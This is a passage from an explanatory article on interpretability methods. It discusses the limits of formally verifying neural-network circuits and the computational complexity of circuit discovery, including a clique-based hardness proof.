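Matching one logit doesn't guarantee the same answer. Suppose the model gives the correct class a logit of 5 and another class 4, while the circuit gives them 4 and 6. The two logits for the correct class differ by 1, which is within the tolerance of 2 used for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the circuit chooses the wrong class.

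The regions were small, with ε between 0.001 and 0.015. When ε on MNIST was increased from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the average verified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. A guarantee over a wider region can therefore require most of the network, which defeats the purpose of finding a circuit.

### Replacement signals from almost the same image

For patching robustness, the baseline was circuits that the greedy search found using zero or mean ablation. Between 33% and 63% of these were robust, depending on the network and the ablation. Proofs again took longer, up to an average of 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10. The researchers excluded cases where the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of the total on CIFAR-10. The reported 46% for zero ablation could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 63% if the verifier had resolved every case.

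The bigger weakness is that the replacement signals come from an image almost identical to the original instead of a corrupted one, so they still carry nearly everything the network needs to recognise it. If ε were zero, the signals from outside the circuit would be exactly the model's own, and an empty circuit would pass. Halving ε from 0.01 to 0.005 shrank the verified MNIST circuits from 17.0 neurons to 11.3. These proofs show that small changes outside the circuit don't matter, which is much weaker than showing that the circuit can do the task without the rest of the network.

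Verifiers also can't yet handle large models. They routinely handle moderately large convolutional networks, but transformers remain difficult, and Hadad and colleagues tested none. Even a perfect proof would not show how the model computes its answer. In the XOR network, the circuit with only v₁ and the circuit with v₂ and v₄ both match the full model on every possible input, but the first passes on x₂ and the second reconstructs it from two different signals.

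### Why searches settle for less

Even with a faster verifier, researchers would still have to choose among an enormous number of possible circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard that choice is in networks made only of MLP layers, treating each neuron as a component. They distinguish circuits that must match the model on one known input from circuits that must match it on every possible input.

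| Task | One known input | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faithful circuit of at most a given size | Intractable | Intractable, and harder |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Feasible | Open |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |

"Feasible" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. "Intractable" means no algorithm can solve the problem that fast for every network, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP. Approximation doesn't help much, because no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

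The proof for one input turns a known hard problem, finding k people in a crowd who all know each other, into a circuit search. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. A pair's neuron switches on only if the neurons for both people are present, and the output switches on only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are on. For k = 3, a working circuit needs an input neuron, an output neuron, three person neurons and three pair neurons, so a circuit of eight neurons exists only if three people all know each other. An efficient method for finding small circuits would also solve the original problem for any k. The network has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty.

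Finding a circuit that matches the model on every input is harder because even checking a proposed circuit may mean considering every input. If each input consists of 100 on/off values, there are 2^100 possible inputs.

By contrast, it is easy to find neurons that respond strongly to one set of images and weakly to another, because each neuron can be tested separately. This helps explain why ranking by activation is appealing despite its weaknesses.

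These results give a good reason to use heuristics, which often work but guarantee little. Adolfi and colleagues point out that ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit in general but is well suited to finding a quasi-minimal one. They think this explains why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs. It may be part of the reason, but noisy scores, unsuitable ablations and small samples can cause the same failures even when the search is easy.

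Heuristics may still work well on trained networks, because the worst-case proof only shows that the search is hard for some specially constructed networks. Solvers often handle large instances of other problems in the same class, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the one-input search into a form that such solvers accept. Trained networks may also have a structure that makes the search easier. For example, if a model contains many redundant circuits, a heuristic is more likely to find one, although it is then harder to say which one explains the model. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks have such helpful structure, citing the mixed results of existing methods, but they don't measure how hard the search is in any trained network.
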